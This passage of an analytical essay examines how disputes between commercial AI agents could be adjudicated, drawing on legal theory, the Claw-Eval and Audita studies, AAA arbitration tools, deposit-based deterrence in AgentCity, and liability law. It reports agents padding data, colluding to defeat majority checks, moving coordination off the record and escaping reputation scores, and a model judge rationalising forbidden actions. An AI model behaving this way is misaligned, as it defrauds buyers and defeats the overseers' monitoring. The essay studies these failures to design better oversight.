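Suppose a marketplace would spend $30,000 writing and testing a rule on labelling estimates, and $2,000 adopting a general standard of fair dealing. Each dispute costs $20 to decide under the rule and $500 under the standard. The rule is cheaper overall from the 59th dispute. Kaplow also counted what people spend learning how the law applies to them before they act, which favours rules further when many people do the same thing and few end up in court. This matters a great deal for AI agents because an agent can run a coded rule before every sale at almost no cost, while predicting what a panel will think fair is expensive and uncertain.

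Kaplow also warned against comparing a crude rule with a subtle standard, since a rule can be as detailed as its author likes. The 59-dispute calculation leaves out the cost of wrong decisions, which will depend on how detailed the rule is and how well its author anticipated later cases.

Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, defined adjudication in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, published in 1978 after his death, by how it lets an affected party take part. People take part in elections by voting, in contracts by bargaining, and in adjudication by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour. By this test, a program that issues a correct penalty from a log has not adjudicated if no argument from the owner could have changed the result, and neither has a human panel that decides from the log without hearing either owner.

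Fuller also thought some problems were unsuited to judges of any kind. His example was dividing a collection of paintings between two museums, where the best home for each painting depends on where the others go. Freezing an agent that supplies twenty others could raise a similar problem. A panel that heard only the agent's owner and the complainant would be deciding for twenty businesses it had not heard from, and would need some way to consult them or reschedule their work.

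### The argument from unforeseen cases

Hart's two limits support an argument that a fixed rule cannot decide unforeseen cases well:

1. A fixed rule uses a finite list of inputs that someone chose before the dispute.
2. Some disputes turn on a fact that is not on the list, or on a choice between aims that nobody had yet faced.
3. If the decisive fact is not on the list, the rule gives the same decision whether the fact is present or absent.
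4. A fact is decisive only if its presence should change the decision.
5. The rule therefore gets at least one of the two versions of the case wrong, and if it gets the other right, that is luck.

The dataset dispute fits this pattern. A rule that checks only the number of rows gives the same result for a file of real counts and an equally long file of estimates. If the supplier should have disclosed the estimates, that result must be wrong for one of the files.

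The argument does not show that a person would do better. To do better, a person must be able to learn the missing fact and give it sensible weight, which is where Fuller's account matters. A human judge helps mainly if the procedure lets the parties introduce new facts and arguments. For example, the bus company can tell an arbitrator why it wanted the figures, and the supplier can reply that everyone in the trade fills gaps this way.

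Defenders of fixed rules can reply that the marketplace should add rules as new cases appear. After this dispute, every listing could carry a field marked "measured" or "estimated". Stone plans something similar. ADRP stores each ruling, and later arbitrators must search for rulings on similar orders and either follow them or explain the difference. A standard would gradually become a set of rules, which is worthwhile for recurring disputes according to Kaplow's arithmetic.

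But someone still has to decide the first case of each new type. Even with the "estimated" field, a supplier could provide real counts from a week when the drivers were on strike. Long rulebooks also develop contradictions. ADRP gives two answers for an arbitrator who misses the deadline, as it does for the useless dataset. Under its table of defaults, the buyer gets a refund, while the text recommends holding the money and appointing another panel.

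Buyers must also write the checks that make automatic decisions possible. One participant in the nine-agent brainstorming session behind ADRP put the chance that a typical order would have enough checks at 25%, and another put it at 35% to 45%. These are guesses, and Stone requires a 90-day trial before full launch to measure the real figure.

### Sending hard cases to a person

A system can let a fixed rule decide easy disputes and send hard ones to a person. How much this helps depends on how well the system identifies hard cases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 disputes are hard. The rule correctly decides 98% of the easy disputes and 50% of the hard ones, while a person correctly decides 85% of either kind.

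| Who decides | Disputes sent to a person | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The rule decides everything | 0 | 68 |
| A person decides everything | 1,000 | 150 |
| A perfect router sends all 100 hard disputes to a person | 100 | 33 |
| A fallible router sends 60 hard and 45 ordinary disputes | 105 | 53 |
| The same router after sellers learn to avoid it: 30 hard and 45 ordinary | 75 | 63 |

Sending an ordinary dispute to the person raises the chance of error by 13 percentage points, and sending a hard one lowers it by 35. Referral therefore reduces errors only if the chance p that the dispute is hard exceeds about 27%, which is the solution to 0.35p > 0.13(1 − p). With these numbers, a system that refers everything slightly unusual would make more mistakes than one that refers nothing.

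The router is itself a fixed rule with a fixed list of inputs, so it has the same weakness it is meant to correct. If a dispute is hard because of a fact that nobody thought to record, the router will classify it as easy, as it would the padded dataset. The ScopeBench results suggested that disagreement among judges can be a warning sign, but it can only appear after more than one judge has reviewed the case.

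ADRP partly avoids this problem by relying on owners to recognise it. An agent can flag something odd, but only an owner can file a dispute, and the owner states the type of complaint when filing. A buyer can also mark a term for human review when it places the order. The bus company's analyst could see that the file was useless, though no program could. This works only for people who notice a problem in time, and Anthropic's office market suggested that many won't.

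Letting owners label their own complaints also creates an incentive to mislabel them. Stone warns that adversaries will file claims of one class under the other's label, and requires software to check that the label matches the evidence. That check is easy when someone alleges a broken signature but submits only a paragraph of grievances. It is harder when a buyer says the agent exceeded its limits and the limits are unclear.

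Suppliers can also exploit a known threshold. A supplier that wants to avoid human arbitrators could sell the two years of passenger counts as four half-year files at $900 each, keeping every sale below the $1,000 threshold. The filing fees would still total $360, but the complaints would go to AI panels and have to be made within 72 hours, so the bus company's analyst would be too late for all four. ADRP applies the threshold to the value of each transaction and has no rule for adding linked sales together. A marketplace could write one, but suppliers might then get around it by splitting the sales between two subsidiaries.

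Random checks are harder to avoid. If people re-examine a random 5% of the disputes that the router classified as easy, a supplier cannot know which of its sales will be reviewed, and the operator can estimate how many hard disputes the router misclassifies. But a sample that small won't help most of the buyers whose disputes are misclassified. Stone recommends a similar check for collusion, in which an independent panel periodically audits randomly chosen rulings.

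### Accepting some wrong results

The remaining reply is that a fixed rule's predictability is worth some wrong results. A late fee that ignores all excuses will occasionally be unfair, but everyone knows about it in advance, can allow for it in the price, and avoids spending $500 arguing over $20. Parties often choose such rules willingly. This is probably the best of the three replies for small, repeated purchases between businesses, although some statutes give people a right to human review whatever the contract says.

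The case for a fixed rule depends on its errors being small and on nobody being able to cause them deliberately. The rule that counts rows might have a 2% error rate when the marketplace tests it on honest sellers. Once sellers know that it cannot detect estimates, some will fill gaps with them rather than pay for real counts. Errors will then become more common, so the designer can't assume the rate will stay at 2%. A late fee is less open to this kind of abuse, because a buyer has little to gain from learning exactly how the clock works.

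Fixed rules work better for facts that a party can't easily fabricate. They are safest when their inputs come from someone with no stake in the result, such as a bank that records when money arrived, and least safe when the seller produces the evidence and knows how the rule will test it.

### Where fixed checks beat a model's judgment

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for using fixed checks where they fit. It gives AI agents 300 tasks, many of them office work, and grades what the agents do. Fixed checks detect specific acts, such as emailing someone the task did not authorise, and a language model grades open-ended matters such as the quality of a report. The researchers compared this mixed system with a language model working alone, which saw the whole transcript and even the source code of the checks, but not the service logs or the final state of the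 files.

The lone model missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the mixed system found, and 15 of the 118 failures to recover from technical faults. Two senior PhD students in computer science reviewed all 27 misses from both groups without knowing which system had flagged them. The final human decisions agreed with the mixed system in 25 cases, including all 12 safety violations. When given the full logs, the lone model still missed the same 12 violations and also raised two false alarms. Its problem was therefore applying the rule, not a lack of evidence, and it sometimes produced justifications for actions that the rule clearly prohibited.

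Only the mixed system had flagged the 27 cases, so reviewing them could not show what that system missed. A set of 100 cases on which the two systems agreed gives some idea, as the reviewers confirmed 94% of the violations that both had reported and 96% of the clean results. The fixed checks were also compared with a model rather than a person, and human judgment determined which answers counted as correct. The result supports letting software match an action against a list, but not letting it decide what goes on the list.

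A fixed check can handle an unclear instruction if someone anticipated the problem. In one task, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang", and the address book has three people of that name. The task's author made it a violation to write to any of them without asking first, and nine of the 14 models scored zero in all three attempts. But any violation the check detects sets the whole safety score to zero, whether it was trivial or disastrous. Ye and colleagues defend this as deliberate, since an agent that takes one forbidden, irreversible action is not safe to use. A penalty on an owner's deposit would need to depend on how serious the violation was.

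### Computing blame from registered duties

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system that is designed to go well beyond detecting rule violations and work out which agents helped cause a harm, how much each contributed, and which of them were at fault. Every agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on, and a tamper-evident record stores them all. After an accident, the system replays events with certain messages changed to test whether the harm would still have happened.

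The system grades each cause by the formula ρ = 1 ÷ (|X| + |W|), where X is a smallest set of messages whose change would have averted the harm, and W is any set of other facts that must be held fixed to show this. Suppose two robots each send a command that would have injured a worker by itself. Stopping only one command would not have prevented the injury, so X contains both, W is empty, and each robot gets a grade of ½. Under a rule that allowed only one culprit, the choice between the robots would be arbitrary.

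In Du and Chen's system, an agent is at fault only if it caused harm and breached a duty that someone registered in advance, in a form that a program can check against the messages the agent sent and received. Du and Chen prove that an agent whose recorded conduct met its duties can never be found at fault, even if other agents conspire against it. They tested this in 600 simulated incidents in which a malicious insider arranged for an innocent agent to become a real cause of the harm. That agent's causal grade rose to 1 every time, but the system never found it at fault. In another 300 simulated accidents with no culprit, the system found nobody at fault, whereas language-model judges always named someone, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer.

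The proofs rest on assumptions that ordinary commerce often fails to meet. The strongest guarantees require components that anyone can rerun exactly, which rules out most commercial models that run on a provider's servers. The proofs also assume that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel and that nobody steals a signing key. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination off the record, about 16% of the responsibility became invisible. On 184 outside logs that could not be rerun, the system identified the responsible agent 41% of the time, no better than model judges. The evidence for its main advantage comes from simulations and teams of models solving school mathematics problems.

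The most important assumption here is the register of duties. If the register required sellers to label estimates, the system could find the supplier's agent at fault. If it did not, the agent would still be a cause of the bus company's loss but would not be at fault. Du and Chen report that changing the duty standard while holding the causal facts fixed reversed findings of fault in 69.8% of cases. Even their "reasonable agent" standard has to be a program that someone wrote beforehand, which makes it a rule in Kaplow's terms, although lawyers use the word "reasonable" for standards.

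Du and Chen also prove that no register can close this gap. Wherever agents can make honest mistakes, a standard that clears every agent that did its duty will also clear some whose wrong output caused harm. To catch all of those in the dataset trade, the register would have to require that every passenger figure be true, and a program could enforce that only if it already had the true figures. Du and Chen present the system's findings as an input to human and legal judgment. The findings could save an arbitrator weeks of argument about who sent what, but the parties would still have to argue about what sellers owe buyers.

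### The American Arbitration Association's schemes

The American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers arbitration, has begun preparing for disputes involving AI agents. According to its April 2026 summary, *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce*, settling these disputes requires answers to four questions: who is behind an action, on whose behalf they acted, what the parties agreed, and how far the agent's authority went. In July the association launched a panel for disputes over digital assets and smart contracts, which are agreements that software carries out (*AAA Launches Web3 Panel for Blockchain, Smart Contract and Digital Asset Disputes*, 2026).

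The American Arbitration Association's main technical contribution is an open standard that it maintains with the company Integra Ledger. *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains that the standard attaches a digital fingerprint of the agreed terms to each payment. Either side can later prove which terms applied, along with the governing law and the method for resolving disputes. The association says this makes an agreement provable but not enforceable. The standard would add little in the dataset dispute, where both sides agree on the wording of the offer.

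The association's AI Arbitrator takes on more of the decision itself, though it was not built specifically for agents' disputes. It opened in November 2025 for construction cases only and now also takes commercial cases, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page. A case must have two parties, rest on documents alone, and have both sides' consent. The human arbitrator holds no hearing (American Arbitration Association, *AI Arbitration Explained*). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that the documents-only limit excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is believable.

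These limits are a routing rule that a person can override. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the association can remove a case it decides is unsuitable, even if the case meets the formal conditions, so it can respond to difficulties that nobody listed in advance.

The software summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties can correct the summaries. It then analyses the issues and drafts an award with brief reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and must sign it before it takes effect. The parties never see the draft or the software's analysis of the key issues. But they can present proofs and written arguments, so the process formally meets Fuller's test, provided the arbitrator engages with those arguments and not just the draft.

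The American Arbitration Association says on its website that a human always decides the outcome. Under its rules, the parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision", which the human then reviews, validates and finalises. An arbitrator who approves every word of the AI's draft would comply with both descriptions. The association reports early savings of at least 35% in cost and 20% to 25% in time, but doesn't give the number of cases. The tool had not issued its first award as of March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

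The bus company's dispute could qualify, since it has two parties and a complete set of documents. It might stop qualifying if the supplier's staff denied knowing about the gap-filling program and the case depended on whether to believe them. Cost is the more immediate obstacle, because under the 2025 rules a claimant pays $2,500, which is 69% of the price of the dataset. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* guidance describes resolving disputes afterwards as uneconomic for large numbers of small transactions, and suggests software that compares promise with delivery before or around the time of payment. That check would catch the missing file but not the padded one.

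The human signature also has a legal purpose. Schmitz, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, says it is questionable whether an award is enforceable under the Federal Arbitration Act, the main US arbitration statute, if no human ultimately signs off on it. That doubt would apply to ADRP's AI panels for purchases under $1,000, and Stone tells operators not to promise that courts will enforce the arrangement. Even a signature may not be enough. According to Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, a Canadian decision set aside an arbitrator's award for relying too heavily on AI. The article also raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance in an award with no obvious errors.

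## Simulated penalties and real legal accountability

When an award relies on AI, doubts about it matter because the winner sometimes needs a court to collect the money. Legal accountability means answering to an authority that can hear the case, make a binding decision and enforce it against a person or organisation. In AgentCity's planned experiments, a penalty only changes a simulated owner's balance.

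### What a legal penalty requires

Suppose the supplier of the padded dataset is in another country, and an arbitrator orders it to refund the full $3,600. The marketplace holds a deposit of only $1,000, so the bus company needs a court in the supplier's country to collect the other $2,600. The company must name a defendant, and an agent's username is not enough. The court must also have jurisdiction, meaning legal authority over the parties and the dispute.

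That court would probably apply the New York Convention of 1958, the treaty under which most countries enforce one another's arbitration awards. Article V lets a court refuse enforcement if the losing party did not get proper notice of the case or was unable to present its side. A marketplace that sent its only notice to the supplier's agent would therefore risk being unable to enforce the award, even if the arbitrator's decision was sound.

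*Some Kind of Hearing* (1975), by the US judge Henry Friendly, lists what a fair hearing might include, such as notice of the grounds, a chance to argue against them, a decision based only on the evidence presented, a statement of reasons and review by a court. Friendly did not think every case needed all of these. A year later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the US Supreme Court told judges to weigh what the person stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and the burden it would place on the government. The decision concerns government agencies, but a private marketplace could use the same test. A $20 late fee might need only a message and a reply form, whereas expelling a business from its main market would need much more.

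The table compares a legal penalty with a deduction from a test account.

| Element | Legal penalty | Simulated deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Identified party | A named person or organisation | A label for an invented owner |
| Jurisdiction | Comes from a statute, a treaty or the parties' agreement | None, although the experimenter controls the account |
| Notice | The party learns of the allegation in time to answer it | At most, a message to a program |
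| Hearing | The party can present evidence and arguments | Only a simulated one, if the designers program it |
| Reasons | The authority explains its decision | A log can record the inputs and the rule |
| Appeal | Another body can correct a mistake | Rerunning the same rule gives the same result |
| Enforcement | Officials can take money or property | Instant, but nobody loses anything |

The simulated deduction comes with a usable form of reasons, and its log may be more complete than a court's file. But it only imitates enforcement, and does so too reliably to be realistic, because winners in real courts often struggle to collect what they are owed.

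If AgentCity operated with real money, its penalties would fall somewhere between the two columns. Software could take a real deposit without a court's help, and an owner who thought the decision wrong would have to sue to get the money back. Without slashing, the party claiming the money would have to go to court to get it.

The money might not reach the victim either. In Ruan and Zhang's published contract code, half of a slashed deposit goes to the system's treasury and half to an insurance pool. The bus company would need a separate claim for its refund, so slashing works more like a fine than compensation.

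### Cover on judgment and force

The legal scholar Robert Cover argued in *Violence and the Word* (1986) that a judge's interpretation of a text differs from a literary critic's because other people enforce it. His essay opens with the sentence "Legal interpretation takes place in a field of pain and death." When a judge decides what a statute means, someone may lose their property, children, freedom or life.

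Cover pointed out that a sentencing hearing easily hides the force behind it. Defendants walk to the cells because guards would use force on anyone who refused. But they usually listen quietly and then go, so the hearing looks like a civil conversation.

A judge's words also have no effect until other people act on them. Cover thought judges therefore have to consider both whether a decision is the best reading of the law and whether marshals and prison officers will carry it out. Dividing the work makes violence easier, because the judge never touches the prisoner and the guard did not choose the sentence.

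Cover wrote mainly about criminal punishment, and a $3,600 refund is much less severe than a prison sentence. Still, if a company ignores a civil judgment, a bailiff may eventually come to enforce it and can call the police. Cover's argument is weaker when the penalty is small and both sides agreed to it in advance, but it still applies.

On Cover's account, a simulated adjudicator interprets rules without giving a legal judgment. Replacing it with people would not change this if their decisions still bound nobody. That limits the check Ruan and Zhang plan, in which three people will judge 50 alerts from a simulation's log. Someone who would hesitate to take $20,000 from a small business may not hesitate when judging a log entry. Real consequences could make reviewers more careful, or just more reluctant to penalise anyone. To find out, researchers would have to compare decisions that take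 real money with decisions that don't.

### When a penalty deters cheating

AgentCity relies on penalties to give owners a reason to keep their agents honest. Ruan and Zhang give a condition for this, which in simpler notation is:

p × s × r > G

Here p is the probability that the system detects the cheating, s is the deposit, r is the share of the deposit taken as a penalty, and G is the gain from cheating. Suppose the system detects 80% of cheating, the deposit is $20,000 and the penalty takes all of it. The expected loss is 0.8 × $20,000, or $16,000. An owner who cares only about money would not cheat to gain $10,000.

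The condition counts every detected violation as a punished one. With a human panel, a detection leads to a penalty only if the panel upholds it. If u is the share of sound detections that the panel upholds, the condition becomes:

p × u × s × r > G

If the panel upholds only 60% of sound detections, the expected loss falls to $9,600 and cheating becomes profitable, even though the detection system and the deposit haven't changed. In this example, the penalty deters cheating only if the panel upholds more than 62.5% of sound detections. A simulation that upholds every sound detection fixes u at 1, so running it more times cannot reveal this failure.

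Penalising innocent owners weakens deterrence too. Suppose the panel upholds 65% of sound detections, which makes the expected loss from cheating $10,400. Suppose also that an honest owner has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and that the panel wrongly upholds half of those alarms. An honest owner therefore loses $500 on average, so cheating adds only $9,900 to an owner's expected loss, which is less than the $10,000 gain.

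The average rate at which the panel upholds complaints can also mislead, because owners may know which cases it tends to reject. If the panel upholds every complaint about a missing file but rejects every complaint about padded data, a supplier that pads its data can expect no penalty, whatever the average rate.

One remedy is for the panel to take back the gain as well. In the example with the 60% panel, an owner who cheats is penalised 48% of the time. If the panel also recovers the $10,000 in those cases, the owner's expected gain falls to $5,200, below the expected penalty of $9,600. A refund order might therefore restore deterrence without a larger deposit.

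### The deposits AgentCity would need

AgentCity's own detection figure rests on several assumptions. For some tasks, three agents do the same work and the system accepts the majority's result. Ruan and Zhang assume that each honest agent has a 50% chance of spotting a manipulated result, and that each agent has a 12% chance of joining a plot. If all three are honest, the chance that at least one spots the manipulation is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If one is dishonest, it is 75%. If two or more are dishonest, they outvote the rest and the chance is zero. Weighting these by how likely each case is gives:

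(0.681 × 0.875) + (0.279 × 0.75) ≈ 0.805

If the agents always make the same mistakes, perhaps because they run on the same model, the figure falls to 0.48. Ruan and Zhang plan to measure these quantities in later experiments.

The default penalty takes about a third of the deposit. At the prototype's lowest deposit, worth 38 cents, this deters cheating only when the gain is below about 10 cents. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge this and tell anyone handling real money to set much higher deposits. For a $100,000 job in which a cheat could take everything, they calculate a deposit of $376,259.

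That deposit is large enough only if the panel upholds every sound detection. If the panel upheld 60% of them, the expected loss would be $60,000, and deterring a $100,000 theft would take a deposit of about $627,000. Ruan and Zhang recommend tripling the basic deposit to allow for errors in their detection estimates. If those estimates were right, the tripled deposit would still deter the theft with a panel that upheld as few as a third of sound detections.

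But the tripled deposit is about $1.13 million for a $100,000 job. An honest owner gets it back, and at a 10% annual cost of capital, locking it up for a day costs about $310. Having the money to deposit is the harder problem, and Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that even the basic deposit could restrict such work to well-funded operators. Honest owners would have to set aside more capital if the panel were less reliable.

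### Would fewer penalties mean that owners had learned?

Ruan and Zhang predict that penalties in the full version of AgentCity will begin early and then become less frequent. They reason that owners who bear the cost of their agents' misconduct will correct the agents. They measure frequency as the share of rounds with at least one penalty, and they will count a rising share as evidence against the prediction.

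They write that a confirmed prediction would be direct evidence that accountability works through owners. In a footnote to the same prediction, they add the caveat that the simulated adjudicator follows fixed rules, so the trend reflects the system's capacity to detect and adjudicate rather than the consistency of real human judges.

A further problem would remain even if the adjudicator were perfect. The main experiment will have 200 agents, about 30 of them adversarial. If each adversarial agent independently has a 10% chance of a penalty in any round, and no other agent is ever penalised, about 96% of rounds will include a penalty. If every owner restrains its agent and the chance halves to 5%, that share falls to about 79%.

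If no owner does anything, but half the adversarial agents stop getting work because their reputation scores have fallen, the figure again falls to 79%. The planned measure therefore can't be used to distinguish owners learning, as in the first case, from bad agents losing business. Penalties would also fall if agents became better at hiding violations.

The researchers could separate some of these explanations. A simulation can record violations as well as penalties, which would show whether agents were behaving better or hiding more of their violations. They could also randomly exempt half the owners from penalties while treating their agents identically. If violations fell equally in both groups, the owners' losses would not be the cause of the drop.

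Even that experiment would only show how simulated owners respond. They have no rent to pay, and they can't resent a decision or decide that a penalty is worth the money. Real people sometimes respond to a penalty by doing more of what it punishes. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled at those six and stayed high after the fine ended. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy.

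Under the deterrence condition, such a small fine should at worst have had no effect. Owners of AI agents are mostly businesses and may feel less guilt than parents, so the result may not apply to them. But an owner who regards slashing as a cost of doing business could well behave like those parents. A better test would give real people deposits that they could keep or lose. A small version seems practical, since Anthropic's office market used real belongings and $100 budgets.

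### Owners who cannot pay or cannot be found

A penalty also deters less when the owner can't pay it in full. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with $20,000 who might cause $200,000 of harm has reason to take only as much care as a $20,000 loss would justify. A deposit guarantees that some money is available, but if the system can take nothing else, the deposit is the most an owner can lose. Courts can pursue an owner's other property, and a legislature can require insurance.

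Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that an owner who is willing to accept the financial loss can keep misbehaving until the system detects it. They leave such owners out of their experiments.

Finding the owner can be just as difficult. Every agent in AgentCity must have an owner's address on record, but the published registration code checks only that the address isn't blank. A blockchain address is a string of characters that anyone can create for free. The design also has a software registrar that checks digital identities, but a valid one doesn't have to include a name or a country where a court could act.

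Other agent systems have the same weakness. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "legal attribution gap". Existing protocols can prove that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but they cannot establish who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. The paper proposes a register that ties each agent to at least one identified legal person. For the bus company, such a register would supply the name the court needs.

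Some agents may have no living owner. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running years after its owner dies. They compare it to a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Maritime law lets a claimant sue the ship itself, and if the owner doesn't appear, a court can have the ship sold to pay the claim. A court might similarly seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software.

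The funds would usually be a better target than the agent's software, because copies of the software may be running elsewhere, whereas a ship can be in only one port. A deposit held by a marketplace already works much like the arrested ship, since the claimant can be paid from it without finding the owner. If the owner has died, though, the payment cannot lead them to supervise an agent more carefully.

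Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues on theoretical grounds for a similar extension. He holds that an agent's owner is ultimately responsible for it, but that responsibility could extend to the agent itself where tracing a decision to any person becomes impractical. A claimant could then blame the agent, but would receive compensation only if the agent had money or insurance.

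### Starting again under a new name

AgentCity's panel can ban an agent, but in the published code the ban applies to the agent's address. The owner could return by registering another agent from a new address and paying a new registration deposit, which is $2.50 in the prototype and would be $10,000 in a system handling $100,000 jobs. The panel can also freeze all of an owner's agents, but only if it can tell who owns them.

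An agent that isn't banned may not need a new address to escape a low reputation score. Once it has no work in progress, it can deregister, which deletes its score and returns its registration deposit. Nothing in the published registration function stops it from registering again immediately with the starting score of 500 out of 1,000. An agent whose score had fallen to 200 would gain from this, because it would earn 15% less per task than one with a score of 500. The code is a design sketch, and a finished version could prevent this by keeping old scores.

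Friedman and Resnick described the general problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001): when people can change identity for free, a community has to distrust newcomers until they prove themselves, which is unfair to honest ones. One of their solutions is an identifier that each person can obtain only once. It could stop an owner from starting again under a new identity, even if it didn't reveal their name, but a court would still need a way to find out who the owner was.

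### Court rulings on automated systems

When a company can be identified, courts have been unwilling to let it blame its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It then argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected the argument, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

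The case had what a simulated penalty lacks, including a named company, a chance to argue and an order that a court could enforce. But the chatbot only gave information, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. The tribunal also easily found that the chatbot's statement was false, whereas the supplier's agent in the dataset dispute said something arguably true.

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange left its market nearly empty, and B2C2's trading program sold ether there at about 250 times the normal price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. When B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the contracts were void because they rested on an obvious mistake. Under Singapore law, that depended partly on what B2C2 had known, but its program, which could not know anything, had made the trades.

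Most judges on Singapore's Court of Appeal looked instead at the programmer's state of mind, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had chosen the extreme price as a fallback for when market data ran short, and the court found that he had not known of any mistake or tried to exploit one. It rejected Quoine's argument that the contracts were void. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and would have let Quoine reverse them.

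The majority's approach suited that program because the program was deterministic, so each trade followed from its programmer's choices. The approach fits the supplier's agent much less well. Nobody at the supplier decided to fill the gaps or worded the answer about coverage, so there may be no relevant human belief to examine. Mance's question would still have an answer, so his approach may be more useful for disputes over AI agents.

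The company that supplies the software can also be held responsible. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a job applicant to pursue a claim that a supplier of AI screening tools had acted as an agent of the employers who used them. "Agent" is a legal term here and refers to the company, not its software. The court did not decide whether the claim was true.

In a much larger case, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models, Blycha and colleagues report. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. If the case reaches judgment, it may help define what care a developer owes to people who never used its product.

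### New liability statutes

California has also written the principle behind *Moffatt* into a statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault. If the statute governed the dataset dispute, the supplier could not defend itself by saying that its agent created the gap-filling program unprompted, but it could still argue that its listing was accurate.

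The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects without proof of negligence. Under Article 7, a court assessing a defect must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. Article 10 lets a court presume a defect in some circumstances, such as when the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence the court has ordered it to produce.

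These rules would not help the bus company, because only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. Money wasted on a poor purchase does not qualify by itself, so the family whose agent booked the wrong weekend would have to rely on contract or consumer law. The directive matters more for agents that control cars, medical devices or household machines.

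### Rights to human review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on an individual. An organisation may make such a decision if a contract requires it, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

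European data protection authorities say that the human reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, so a person who approves everything does not satisfy the rule. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice also closed off a way around the rule by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

Article 22 protects only individuals, so it would cover a freelance data seller but not the supplier, which is a company. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article, partly to make it easier for organisations to rely on the contract exception.

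A company may be better protected by Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied to most online platforms since February 2024. If a platform removes a listing or suspends an account because it considers the content illegal or against its terms, the user has at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not rely solely on automation. Small platforms are generally exempt.

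If a marketplace suspended the supplier's listing for containing undisclosed estimates, the supplier could probably use this procedure. Article 20 less clearly covers a decision to take a deposit. The right also applies only after the platform has acted, so an automated suspension could hurt the supplier's business for weeks before anyone reviewed it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign competent people to oversee them. These duties do not entitle the supplier to have a person reconsider its case. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation.

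High-risk systems include AI that helps courts apply the law to facts, and AI used similarly in alternative dispute resolution. An AI panel of the kind Stone proposes for small purchases could therefore fall under the oversight duty. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for this category, so a marketplace would need to check the amended text before relying on either date.

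A simulated adjudicator meets none of these requirements by itself, and it doesn't need to, because its decisions affect no one. A designer who moves a fixed rule from the experiment into a marketplace, where it takes real deposits, may need people to review its decisions even if the rule outperforms them.

### When private penalties work without courts

Defenders of AgentCity can reply that penalties can work without a court to enforce them. Traders policed one another long before there were reliable courts, and some still prefer to. In *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described how diamond dealers in New York settled disputes through their own club. Its arbitrators could fine or suspend members, and the club could tell diamond exchanges around the world if a dealer refused to pay. Dealers sold expensive stones on little more than a handshake, because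 they would have lost their livelihood if they lost their reputation.

The economics are simple. If a supplier makes a profit π each month and has a probability β of remaining in business from one month to the next, its expected future profit is:

π × β ÷ (1 − β)

With a profit of $500 a month and a 95% chance of continuing each month, the supplier's expected future profit is $9,500. If cheating leads to certain expulsion, the supplier will not cheat the bus company for $3,600, even with no deposit. But a supplier that plans to leave next month, or that can return tomorrow under another name, has almost nothing to lose.

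Private penalties therefore work best among traders who deal with one another repeatedly, hear about cheating quickly and can't easily replace a lost reputation. They suit small sales in an established marketplace, where a lawsuit would cost more than the dispute is worth. AgentCity's public record could help by showing every buyer an agent's history, as long as owners can't erase it by registering again.

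The diamond dealers still had some legal backing, since New York courts would enforce their arbitrators' awards if necessary. They also knew one another, often through family and religious ties, and Bernstein thought this helped the system succeed. Strangers who trade through software have few such ties, so they must rely more on deposits and verified identities.

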